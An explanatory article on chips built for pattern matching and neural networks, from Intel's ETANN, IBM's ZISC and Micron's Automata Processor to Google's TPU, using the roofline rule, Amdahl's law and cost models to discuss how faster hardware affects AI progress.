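# Chips built for pattern matching and neural networks, and their effect on the pace of AI progress

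## What pattern-matching chips compute, and how a faster chip could speed AI up

A pattern-matching chip is a processor that scores how closely an input resembles each of a set of stored patterns. For example, it might compare the pixels of a handwritten digit with the strokes that make up digits. Engineers have built such chips since the late 1980s. Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image generators, rely mainly on the same calculation. Their stored patterns are weights, which are numbers that the network learns from data and then uses in every calculation. An accelerator is a chip that does this work faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that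 tracks AI hardware.

### Matching as multiplication

Take an input of three numbers, (2, 0, 1), and two stored patterns, A = (2, 0, 1) and B = (0, 2, 1). To score the input against a pattern, multiply the numbers position by position and add up the products:

- Pattern A: 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 5
- Pattern B: 2×0 + 0×2 + 1×1 = 1

The input matches A better than B. A pattern that is the exact opposite of the input, (−2, 0, −1), would score −5. Mathematicians call this score the dot product. Patterns with larger numbers can score higher even when they are a poor match. The pattern (9, 9, 9), for example, would score 27 with the same input without resembling it much. The comparison is therefore fair only between patterns of similar overall size, as A and B are. In a neural network, training determines the sizes of the weights.

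In *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks*, Mackie, Graf and two colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs (1988) observed that pattern-recognition and neural-network algorithms often need the dot products of one input with many stored patterns. A program can use these dot products as scores, either keeping every pattern that scores above a threshold to find which features the input contains, or picking the highest-scoring pattern to classify the input. One of their chips held 49 patterns of 49 bits each and computed all 49 dot products at once, in under a millionth of a second.

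A layer of a neural network does much the same with learned weights. It scores its input against hundreds or thousands of patterns, applies a simple function to each score (often one that turns negative scores into zero), and passes the results to the next layer. If the patterns are written as the rows of a matrix, or grid of numbers, the layer computes the scores by multiplying that matrix by the input. To score several inputs at once, it multiplies one matrix by another. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, describes the transformer, the design behind almost all current large language models, as a sequence of such matrix multiplications with simpler steps in between. He estimates that training a leading model takes about 10^25 multiply-and-add steps. The weights deep inside a large model seldom look like anything a person would recognise, so "pattern" is a loose word for them, but the arithmetic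 is the same as in the three-number example.

### Where a general-purpose processor loses time and energy

An ordinary computer is poorly suited to pattern matching because, as Mackie and colleagues described it, a very fast processor works on two pieces of data at a time while many megabytes of memory sit idle. They proposed scattering many tiny processors among the stored data, each wired to do one operation. This was feasible because the stored patterns change rarely compared with the inputs, and because the calculation is always the same and tolerates low precision. Both conditions still hold for a trained neural network.

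The waste is clearest in energy use. *Efficient Embedded Computing* (Dally, Balfour and colleagues, 2008) breaks down the energy used by an efficient embedded processor, the kind found in consumer devices. Each arithmetic operation used 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but supplying its instructions took another 70 and supplying its data took 47. Arithmetic accounted for 6% of the total. The paper estimates that a carefully designed hardwired chip uses about 5 picojoules per operation, compared with 250 for a very efficient embedded processor and 20,000 for a popular laptop processor.

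A chip that always performs the same operation can drop most of the instruction overhead. The energy used to move data is harder to cut, especially when the data is in DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold whatever does not fit on the processor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and about 5 picojoules for each bit read from DRAM. Fetching one 16-bit weight from DRAM takes around 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it. Moving that weight across the processor chip takes about 10 picojoules. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a similar gap for an older generation of chips, with 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit DRAM access and a few picojoules for a calculation.

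An accelerator saves the most energy when it fetches a weight once and uses it many times, or when it keeps the weight in SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor chip. Faster or more efficient arithmetic alone saves much less. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that in most programs for ordinary processors, the memory system uses more energy than the processor. Even a processor that used no energy would therefore cut the total by less than half, unless the new design also left the memory mostly idle.

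### From flexible to narrow

Chips range from general-purpose to highly specialized. A CPU, or central processing unit, runs any program and handles one varied stream of instructions well. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel but still suits very different jobs. Peake notes that the same GPU trains transformers, renders graphics and runs scientific simulations. An FPGA is more specialized, though its owner can reconfigure its internal wiring after manufacture. The most specialized chip is the ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, whose designers fix its purpose before manufacture, as Google did with its Tensor Processing Unit. ASICs range from chips that accept almost any neural network to chips that run exactly one.

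*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that AI chips, including GPUs, are tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs on AI work. It equates a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of ordinary CPU improvement.

Narrow chips also have drawbacks. In 2008 Dally and colleagues estimated that a typical ASIC takes two years and $20 million or more to design, and warned that the long design cycle leaves ASICs well behind the latest algorithms. Their work also suggests that some of the energy gap between programmable and hardwired chips is avoidable. They designed a programmable processor that kept instructions and data in tiny stores beside the arithmetic units. On their test programs, it used 1.5 to 3 times the energy of an ASIC, while ordinary embedded processors used about 50 times as much as an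 ASIC. A fixed-purpose chip therefore has to beat a well-designed programmable chip, which is harder than beating an ordinary CPU. Patel and Singh conclude that GPUs remain the default, and that ASICs are the better choice when the work is stable and the volume is high.

The gain from specialized chips also can't be repeated indefinitely. Mackie and colleagues remarked that putting an algorithm into custom silicon brings its impressive speed-up only once, and that later gains depend on the same manufacturing advances that improve every other chip. Lower-precision number formats have a similar limit. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput (the total work it does per second), and common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

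### Training, prefill and decode

Chips do two different jobs for neural networks, training and inference. Training sets the network's weights. The chip runs batches of examples through the network, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats these steps for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to get an output, without changing the weights.

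For a language model, inference itself has two phases. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, it reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every token in the prompt. In the decode phase, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must finish one before starting the next. For every new token, the chip has to go through the model's weights again and read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens and grows with the text.

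In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google write that prefill resembles training and usually keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while in decode those units mostly wait for data from memory. They add that no GPU or Google Tensor Processing Unit had yet been designed solely for language-model inference, and that the inference versions were scaled-down training chips.

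### The roofline rule

How long a chip waits depends on two of its ratings and one property of the work. The ratings are peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and the arithmetic units. The property of the work is how many operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. The rule is:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

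The name comes from the graph of this formula, which slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roof. Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* explains that bandwidth sets the slope. Peak arithmetic sets the height of the flat part, and the two parts meet at peak arithmetic divided by bandwidth.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 GPU, for example, at 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 9,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which puts the corner at 1,125 operations per byte. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts decode for a single user at about two operations per byte of weights, a multiplication and an addition. That is correct for 8-bit weights, but a byte holds two 4-bit weights, so they need about four operations per byte. The table counts only the traffic in weights.

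| Work on a B200, 4-bit weights | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 4 | 32 | 0.4% |
| Decode, 64 users at once | 256 | 2,048 | 23% |
| Prefill, 1,000-token prompt | 4,000 | 9,000 | 100% |

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The B200 can read all the weights about 230 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 230 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would double that user's speed, but doubling its arithmetic would not change it.

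Serving many users together, called batching, recovers much of the loss because the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. But a user may have to wait for the batch, which adds latency (the delay before one result arrives). Each user also needs a separate key-value cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data fetched per user. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of the size just used, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up 42.9 gigabytes at a context of 128,000 tokens, in 16-bit numbers. That is more than the model's weights take up in 4-bit numbers.

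Chips' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth, which suits decode poorly. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Each generation therefore had to do more operations per byte of memory traffic to use its full arithmetic speed.

Peak arithmetic is therefore also a poor guide to how much useful inference a chip can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная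 мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives more detail. The index assumes requests with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. For that workload, it rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the older H200, a far bigger lead than the GB300 has in peak arithmetic. But in a test with one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the throughput that the index predicted. The eightfold figure probably reflects what the hardware could do once the software catches up.

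### Amdahl's law

Suppose a chip really does speed up its part of a job. The whole job speeds up by less, because the rest of it takes as long as before. Computer scientists call the formula for this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a step takes up a share p of the original time and a chip makes that step s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The Bell Labs chip with the 49 patterns helped a computer read handwritten numerals. Mackie and colleagues reported that it made one step, the search for features, more than 1,000 times faster. If that step had taken 90 of every 100 seconds, a thousandfold speedup would have cut it to 0.09 seconds. The other 10 seconds would have remained, so the whole program would have run 9.9 times faster. An infinitely fast chip would have made it only 10 times faster. If the step had taken half the program's running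 time, the thousandfold speedup would have made the program about twice as fast.

The law assumes that the job stays the same, but people who get a faster machine tend to give it more of the work it does quickly, such as a bigger model or another round of experiments. The job may then take almost as long as before but produce better results. A good part of chips' contribution to AI research plausibly comes from this extra work.

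### Four routes from a faster chip to AI progress

A faster chip can speed AI up most directly by making training cheaper. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016, but Epoch AI estimates that it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found breakdowns. When computation gets cheaper, a company can train a larger model on the same budget, or test more variants before committing to one. CSET estimated that the same AI application can cost tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose ones.

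A chip can also make inference cheaper or faster, and these are separate benefits. Cheaper inference provides more tokens for the same money, which matters when capacity is short. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that the price of access to frontier capabilities will rise and everyday users will shift to smaller models. Faster inference shortens the wait for each result. Ma and Patterson point out that this wait is considerably longer with reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. An agent that has to write 100,000 tokens needs about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and less than 2 minutes at 1,000. If it also spends ten minutes running tests, which faster inference doesn't shorten, the whole task gets 2.3 times faster instead of ten, as Amdahl's law predicts. Researchers benefit from both cheaper and faster inference, because much of their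 experimental work is itself inference: testing models, generating training data, or letting a model attempt a problem thousands of times so that training can reinforce the successful attempts.

A faster chip can also make methods practical that nobody could practically use before. The Bell Labs group said that their chip allowed experiments that would have taken too long to simulate on an ordinary computer. The best-known case is AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats it as the point at which deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off thanks to GPUs. This kind of gain is hard to express as a speed-up, because nobody would have run the experiment on slower hardware.

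The last route can also slow progress. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Good ideas that suit the hardware badly can then look like failures. In her view, specialised chips worsen this problem by making it more expensive to work on anything they do not support. A chip that greatly cuts the cost of transformers, for example, makes every alternative relatively more expensive.

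It is less obvious which ideas lose out. *Beyond Moore's Law* suggests that text diffusion, which produces many tokens together and refines them in repeated passes, might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. Ma and Patterson's analysis suggests otherwise for today's hardware, because diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which they call relatively easy to deliver. Future chips could put diffusion at a disadvantage if they cut back arithmetic to suit decode.

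Fitting a model to its chip doesn't always make the model worse. Patel and Singh interpret a series of changes to the transformer as responses to scarce memory bandwidth. An early change shrank the key-value cache but lowered quality somewhat. A later one, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shrank it roughly tenfold with comparable or better quality.

Researchers can influence hardware in turn. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a market to build for. A research group can change an algorithm in weeks, but chips take longer to develop, so a designer who starts today has to guess which algorithms people will be running when the chip arrives.

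## The first pattern-matching chips: Intel's ETANN, IBM's ZISC and Micron's Automata Processor

In 1989, more than twenty years before neural networks came to dominate AI research, Intel announced the 80170 ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), a chip built only to run small neural networks. IBM followed in the 1990s with the ZISC, which compared an input with stored examples. In the 2010s the memory maker Micron announced the Automata Processor, which searched for patterns in a stream of symbols. None of the three found a large market, and no well-known AI result depended on any of them.

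Matching inside memory was already an old idea when these chips put it on a single piece of silicon. *Annotated PIM Bibliography* (Kogge, 2025) describes STARAN, a computer that Goodyear Aerospace delivered in the early 1970s for work such as air traffic control. Each of its memory modules had 256 one-bit processors built in, and STARAN was orders of magnitude faster than conventional machines on several benchmarks.

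### ETANN: weights as electric charge

ETANN calculated with electric currents instead of binary digits. Each weight was stored as charge trapped in a memory cell, which held it even with the power off. A small circuit multiplied the weight by the input, a voltage, and put out a current proportional to the product. These circuits fed their currents into one shared wire, where they added together to give the dot product. Another circuit compressed the total into a limited range and passed it on as the output of one "neuron".

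The chip had 64 neurons and two arrays of 5,120 weights each, according to WikiChip's *ETANN*. One chip could act as a two-layer network by running an input through the first array, holding the 64 results in a buffer, and sending them through the second array using the same neurons. It drew at most 2 watts. Intel claimed 2 billion connections a second, where a connection is one input multiplied by one weight. At that rate, a pass through all 10,240 weights takes about 5 microseconds.

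A typical high-end PC of 1989 had an 80386 processor running at up to 20 megahertz, according to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*. Even if it could have done a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle, it would have completed only 20 million of these pairs a second. ETANN was therefore at least 100 times as fast in theory, though its sums were accurate only to about 6 bits.

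Changing the weights was much slower than using them. Each change took hundreds of microseconds, and repeated rewriting wore out the memory cells. At 200 microseconds each, rewriting all the weights one after another would take about two seconds, enough time for the chip to process 400,000 inputs. Despite its name, ETANN was therefore far better suited to inference than to training.

AT&T was building analog chips in the same period. One was an associative memory, which takes a damaged or partial pattern and returns the complete stored one. Tech Monitor reported that it had 54 amplifiers and 75,000 transistors and could recall 10 stored patterns in half a microsecond. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a later Bell Labs chip that computed over 100 billion connections a second, 50 times Intel's figure for ETANN. But the Bell Labs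 chip's weights were single bits, so each connection carried much less information.

Intel had a fast chip in ETANN but little idea who would want it. Dvorak, a columnist, visited the developers for *PC Magazine* and reported that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." The Computer History Museum mentions at least one military attempt to build a missile seeker around ETANN, but describes the neural networks of the time as "pretty much a dead end in terms of applications." WikiChip's description of ETANN as the first successful commercial neural-network chip therefore seems generous.

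Intel switched to digital circuits for its next neural-network chip, the Ni1000, which it developed with the company Nestor. The Ni1000 could classify 40,000 patterns a second, but prototypes running Nestor's text-recognition software in 1994 read only about 100 handwritten characters a second. Either each character needed hundreds of comparisons, or the rest of the program took most of the time, as Amdahl's law would predict.

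### ZISC: the nearest stored example

IBM developed the ZISC036 in Paris in partnership with the inventor Guy Paillet. The chip runs no program, hence the name ZISC, or Zero Instruction Set Computer. A host computer sends it an input of up to 64 bytes and reads out the answer.

Each of the chip's 36 neurons stores one example and computes the input's distance from it. One way to measure this distance is to subtract the two patterns number by number, ignore the minus signs, and add up the differences. From the input (2, 0, 1), the pattern (2, 0, 1) is at distance 0 and (0, 2, 1) is at distance 4. The pattern (9, 9, 9), which had the highest dot product, is at distance 24, making it the worst match of the three. Park, who presented Intel's digital pattern-recognition chip, listed both this distance and the dot product among the usual measures of a match.

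All the neurons make their comparison at the same time, and the chip reports the nearest example. Liebman (1998), in *From CISC to RISC to ZISC*, compares this to finding someone in a stadium by calling their name over the loudspeakers instead of asking at each seat. Adding chips makes room for more examples without slowing the search.

Training was equally simple. If no neuron recognised an input, the system stored that input in an unused neuron with its correct label. If a neuron responded to an input it shouldn't have, the system narrowed the range of inputs it responded to. Training one neuron took less than a microsecond, according to *IBM's Zero Instruction Set Computer* (LeBouthillier, 2000).

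LeBouthillier says the chip can process up to 250,000 inputs a second and repeats the manufacturer's claim that a conventional processor would need to run 2 billion instructions a second to match it. The claim is plausible, because comparing each input with 36 examples of 64 bytes takes 576 million byte comparisons a second, and an ordinary processor needs three or four instructions for each. *Experience with the IBM ZISC036 Neural-Network Chip* (Lindsey and colleagues, 1995), which reports tests on a particle-physics task, gives a matching speed of 4 microseconds per input.

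Paillet went further in *Silicon neural networks learn as they compute*, writing that even a 200-megahertz Pentium was at least a hundred times too slow for real-time work such as video and speech recognition, though he had an interest in saying so. That Pentium could start at most two instructions per clock cycle, or 400 million a second, which made a single ZISC036 about five times faster. A hundredfold lead would have taken about 20 ZISC036 chips.

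Capacity was a bigger problem than speed. One chip held 2,304 bytes of examples, and in 1998 a board with a single chip cost about $1,000. Storing 10,000 examples would have taken 278 chips. The method also depended on someone choosing good features to compare, whereas a multi-layer neural network can learn them. In Paillet's example of finding part of a face in an image, ordinary software first summarised the grey levels at each position, and the chip only matched the summaries.

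Most uses were in industry. Liebman describes a farm machine that photographed twelve rows of crops at a time and sprayed only the weeds, a people counter in France, and a system at Lawrence Livermore that checked laser optics for cracks. Physicists also tried the chip in a search for the Higgs boson (Lindblad et al., 1995).

ZISC had a long line of successors. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Inside Neuromorphic Computing*, Paillet says that his company General Vision had delivered such chips since about 2007 and had licensed the design to Intel. By 2015 Intel was using the design in a chip for wearable devices to recognise movements, according to *Startup's Tech is Intel's Quark Neural Network* (Clarke, 2015). The NM500 of 2017 had 576 neurons of up to 256 bytes each, according to Embedded Computing Design. That is 64 times the capacity of the ZISC036, but the increase took more than twenty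 years. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have multiplied capacity by more than a thousand in that time. The comparison is rough because the NM500 was a low-power chip for small devices, but the line clearly never attracted the investment that ordinary processors did.

### The Automata Processor: patterns in a stream

A database search normally keeps the data in memory and compares it with one query at a time. Some chips instead keep the queries in memory and compare them with the data as it streams past. NEC's string-search chip, a prototype from the same period as AT&T's associative memory, held up to 64 search strings of at most 8 characters each. Tech Monitor reported that the chip compared each incoming character with all the strings at once, at a claimed 10 million characters a second, and could flag near matches such as misspellings.

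Micron's Automata Processor generalised this approach. It contained a large number of simple elements, each set to respond to certain symbols and linked to others. An element switches on if it accepts the current symbol and an element linked to it was on one step earlier. To find the word "cat", for example, a user links three elements, for *c*, *a* and *t*, and lets the first respond at any time. In the stream "cacat":

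1. The *c* element switches on.
2. The *a* element switches on, because *c* was on just before.
3. The next symbol is *c*, so the *t* element stays off, and the *c* element starts a new attempt.
4. The *a* element switches on again.
5. The *t* element switches on, and the chip reports a match.

Thousands of such chains can run side by side, and the chip processes each symbol in the same time however many chains are running. Micron could build this out of memory because a memory chip already reads a whole row of cells at once. The incoming symbol selects the row, and each cell in that row stores whether one element matches the symbol.

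Micron's *Automata processing naturally inspired by neural networks* (2014) answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the Automata Processor was a "brain chip". The chip's elements resemble neurons in being simple, numerous and densely connected. But their outputs are either on or off, whereas a neural network needs graded scores that reflect how strongly each piece of evidence counts. The design was therefore better suited to searching for known sequences than to the kind of learning that was then transforming AI. Kogge lists the Automata Processor among commercial or near-commercial systems, but Micron later stopped developing it.

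### How long a lead lasts

A specialised chip doesn't get faster after its release, but its competitors do. If it starts out L times as fast as ordinary processors, and they improve by a share r each year, they catch up after t years, where

(1 + r)^t = L, so t = ln L / ln(1 + r)

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) puts the improvement at 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 on a standard benchmark. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts ln 10 / ln 1.52 = 5.5 years. The rates in the table come from slides by Thompson (2020), and the durations are calculated with this formula.

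| Period | Yearly improvement in ordinary processors | Duration of a tenfold lead | Duration of a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 11 years | 22 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 20 years | 41 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 59 years | 117 years |

Another estimate is that ordinary processors were improving by only 3% a year by the late 2010s, a rate at which they would take 78 years to close a tenfold lead. The 3% is rounded down from a doubling every 20 years, which is closer to 3.5% a year and gives 66 years. Neither figure is a forecast, since no growth rate is likely to hold for that long. But ordinary processors were no longer likely to overtake a good specialised chip within its working life, though other specialised chips, including GPUs, still could.

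### When a specialised chip pays

A long lead isn't enough if too few people buy the chip to cover the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer who can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of ordinary chips, replaced every four years. The specialised chip is worth buying if it does more work in total over that time, which means that

speed-up ≥ ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + r))

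T is the number of years the same money would keep the buyer supplied with ordinary chips. The right-hand side is the average speed of those chips over the T years, relative to their speed at the start.

T depends on how many specialised chips the designer sells. Thompson and Spanuth assume a fixed cost of $30 million and a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip. An ordinary chip also costs $50 to make, but it sells in large enough numbers that fixed costs add only $50 more. If a company sells 167,000 specialised chips, fixed costs add $180 to each, for a total of $230. The same money would buy 2.3 ordinary chips, which would last 9.2 years if used one after another. If ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over those years is about ten times their starting speed. At this sales volume, a specialised chip therefore breaks even if it is about ten times as fast as the first ordinary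 chip.

The 48% is a US government estimate of how fast performance per dollar improved from 2000 to 2004. By 2008–2013 it had fallen to 8%, which greatly reduces the number of chips a company has to sell:

| Speed-up over ordinary chips | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

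The figures in the last column are probably too low. With sales of only 27,000, each specialised chip costs about $1,160, as much as 11.6 ordinary ones, so the model assumes the buyer will use it for 46 years. A buyer who replaces hardware every few years would need a lower price and therefore a larger market. The table also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth put at $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

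They expect the shift to specialised chips to reinforce itself. Each group of users that leaves ordinary processors reduces the money available to develop the next generation, so those processors improve more slowly and more users leave. Applications with enough demand for their own chips end up in a "fast lane", while the rest stay on processors that barely improve. That would worsen the disadvantage Hooker described for ideas that specialised chips do not support.

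### Why the early chips failed

The simplest explanation is that ordinary processors caught up. This fits the ZISC036 fairly well, since a fivefold lead lasts less than four years when ordinary processors improve by 52% a year. Vision Systems Design's *GigE cameras to embed neural-net processor* reports that one company deployed more than 30 fish-inspection systems. Most had a ZISC chip in the camera, but some ran a software simulation of the same neurons on an ordinary smart camera. The explanation fits ETANN poorly, because a hundredfold lead would have lasted about 11 years and Intel struggled to find uses for the chip from the start. It fits the Automata Processor worst, because Micron introduced it when ordinary processors were improving by only about 12% a year.

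Software also matters, but it probably wasn't decisive for ETANN or ZISC. Intel sold ETANN with a training system, software and drivers for a PC, and one of ZISC's selling points was that it avoided complex programming. Users of the Automata Processor had more work to do, because they had to restate their problems as networks of linked elements. In October 2014, Micron described the tools for doing this as only recently available. Programming difficulty has also hurt better-funded chips. Thompson and Spanuth partly blame it for the end of the Cell processor, which IBM, Sony and Toshiba discontinued three years after it appeared in the PlayStation 3.

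The weak algorithms these chips ran explain more of their limited effect on AI. ZISC could only compare inputs with stored examples. ETANN could run a real neural network, but only a tiny one. Holding the weights of Llama 3 70B would take nearly 7 million ETANN chips. Thompson and Spanuth write that interest in neural networks faded after the mid-1990s because even modest networks needed more calculation than the computers of the time could supply. ETANN did offer a great deal of calculation very cheaply, but researchers needed to train larger networks, and its few, slow-to-change weights were little help with that. GPUs had much more memory and could update weights freely, which is why AlexNet ran on them in 2012.

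The small market was probably more a result of the weak algorithms than a separate cause. Thirty fish-inspection systems fall far short of the tens of thousands of chips in Thompson and Spanuth's table, even allowing for lower design costs in the 1990s. Demand reached that scale only once neural networks worked well enough for millions of people to use them every day. Google was among the first companies to face such demand, and its Tensor Processing Unit became the first lasting success among chips built only for neural networks.

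## Google's Tensor Processing Unit

The Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is Google's accelerator for neural networks. The first version went into Google's data centres in 2015 and could only run trained networks. Later versions could also train networks, and in 2026 Google introduced separate chips for training and inference.

### Why Google built its own chip

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe how the project began in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google's engineers had considered special-purpose hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could have used it ran almost for free on spare capacity in the data centres. In 2013 the engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks on ordinary processors would force Google to double its data centres.

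Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team began with FPGAs but found that they could not compete with the GPUs of the time. It then designed an ASIC and had it running in data centres within 15 months. Because of this rush, the chip had no circuits for skipping multiplications by zero, and at 10% load it still drew 88% of its full-load power.

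Google built the TPU for its own use and knew roughly how much work was coming, whereas Intel had built ETANN without knowing who would want it. Software was also less of an obstacle, because Google's developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, a programming framework that already ran on CPUs and GPUs, and could move them to the TPU without rewriting them for the new hardware. A typical network took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code.

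### How a systolic array reuses each number

The first TPU is built around a grid of 256 × 256 cells, or 65,536. Each cell multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total, 700 million times a second. The grid can do 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. Control circuits take up just 2% of the chip.

To save energy, the engineers wanted to do as many multiplications as possible per memory read. They chose a systolic array, a grid in which numbers move from cell to cell at regular intervals.

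Suppose a small grid has two rows and two columns, and the task is to score two inputs, X = (5, 6) and Y = (7, 8), against two patterns, A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 4). The chip first loads pattern A into the left column and pattern B into the right column, and these weights stay where they are. The inputs then enter from the left. The first numbers of X and Y (5, then 7) travel along the top row, and the second numbers (6, then 8) travel along the bottom row one step behind. At each step, a cell does four things:

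- It multiplies the number arriving from the left by its own weight.
- It adds the total arriving from the cell above, if there is one.
- It passes the new total down.
- It passes the input number on to the right.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 2) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×3 = 15 | 5 + 6×2 = 17 | |
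| 3 | | 7×3 = 21 | 7 + 8×2 = 23 | 15 + 6×4 = 39 |
| 4 | | | | 21 + 8×4 = 53 |

The four scores come out of the bottom row. X scores 17 against A and 39 against B, while Y scores 23 and 53. The bottom row must run one step late so that the 6 reaches its cell at the same time as the total from the 5.

The grid did eight multiplications but read only eight numbers from memory, four weights and four inputs. A processor that read both numbers from memory for each multiplication would have needed 16 reads, plus somewhere to keep the intermediate totals.

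A larger grid avoids more reads. In the TPU, each input number passes through 256 cells, and the grid reuses each weight for every input in the batch. For a batch of 200 inputs, the full grid does 13.1 million multiplications after reading about 117,000 numbers. Reading both numbers separately for each multiplication would take 26.2 million reads, about 225 times as many.

The grid still has to wait for its weights, which come from DRAM at only 34 gigabytes a second. A full set of 65,536 one-byte weights takes 1.9 microseconds to arrive, and in that time the grid could process about 1,350 inputs. With a batch of 200, it works for 200 clock cycles and then sits idle for about 1,150 until the next weights are ready. It therefore runs at 15% of its peak speed, as the roofline rule also predicts.

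### The 2017 measurements

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's workload at Google. Two were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks described earlier, which made up 61% of the workload. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as sentences and made up 29%. The last two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which suit images and other grids and made up 5%. The six included part of Google Translate, the RankBrain system used in Google's search engine, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a human champion at Go.

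The comparison chips were an 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU and one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 GPU card. The roofline limits below are calculated from the memory bandwidth and how many times each network uses a weight per fetch.

| Network | Uses of each weight per fetch | Roofline limit (trillion operations per second) | Measured speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed relative to the GPU |
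|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 times |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 60.0 times |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 8.0 times |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 times |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 25.4 times |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 26.3 times |

The TPU ran four of the six networks at less than 15% of its peak speed, but still beat the GPU on three of those four. On an average weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15.3 times as fast as the GPU and 29.2 times as fast as the CPU.

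Google kept its chip prices secret, so the team used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. For whole servers, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU. Excluding the host computer's power raised these ratios to 25 to 29 for the GPU and 41 to 83 for the CPU.

Part of the TPU's lead over the GPU came from a deadline set by the developers of the neural network MLP0, who required nearly all answers within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could therefore process only 16 inputs at a time, while the TPU could process 200. Under that limit, the TPU handled 225,000 inputs a second and the GPU 13,461, a ratio of 16.7. With looser deadlines and larger batches, they handled 280,000 and 36,465, a ratio of 7.7. Both comparisons are fair, but for different jobs. Training has no such deadline, so a GPU could use larger batches there.

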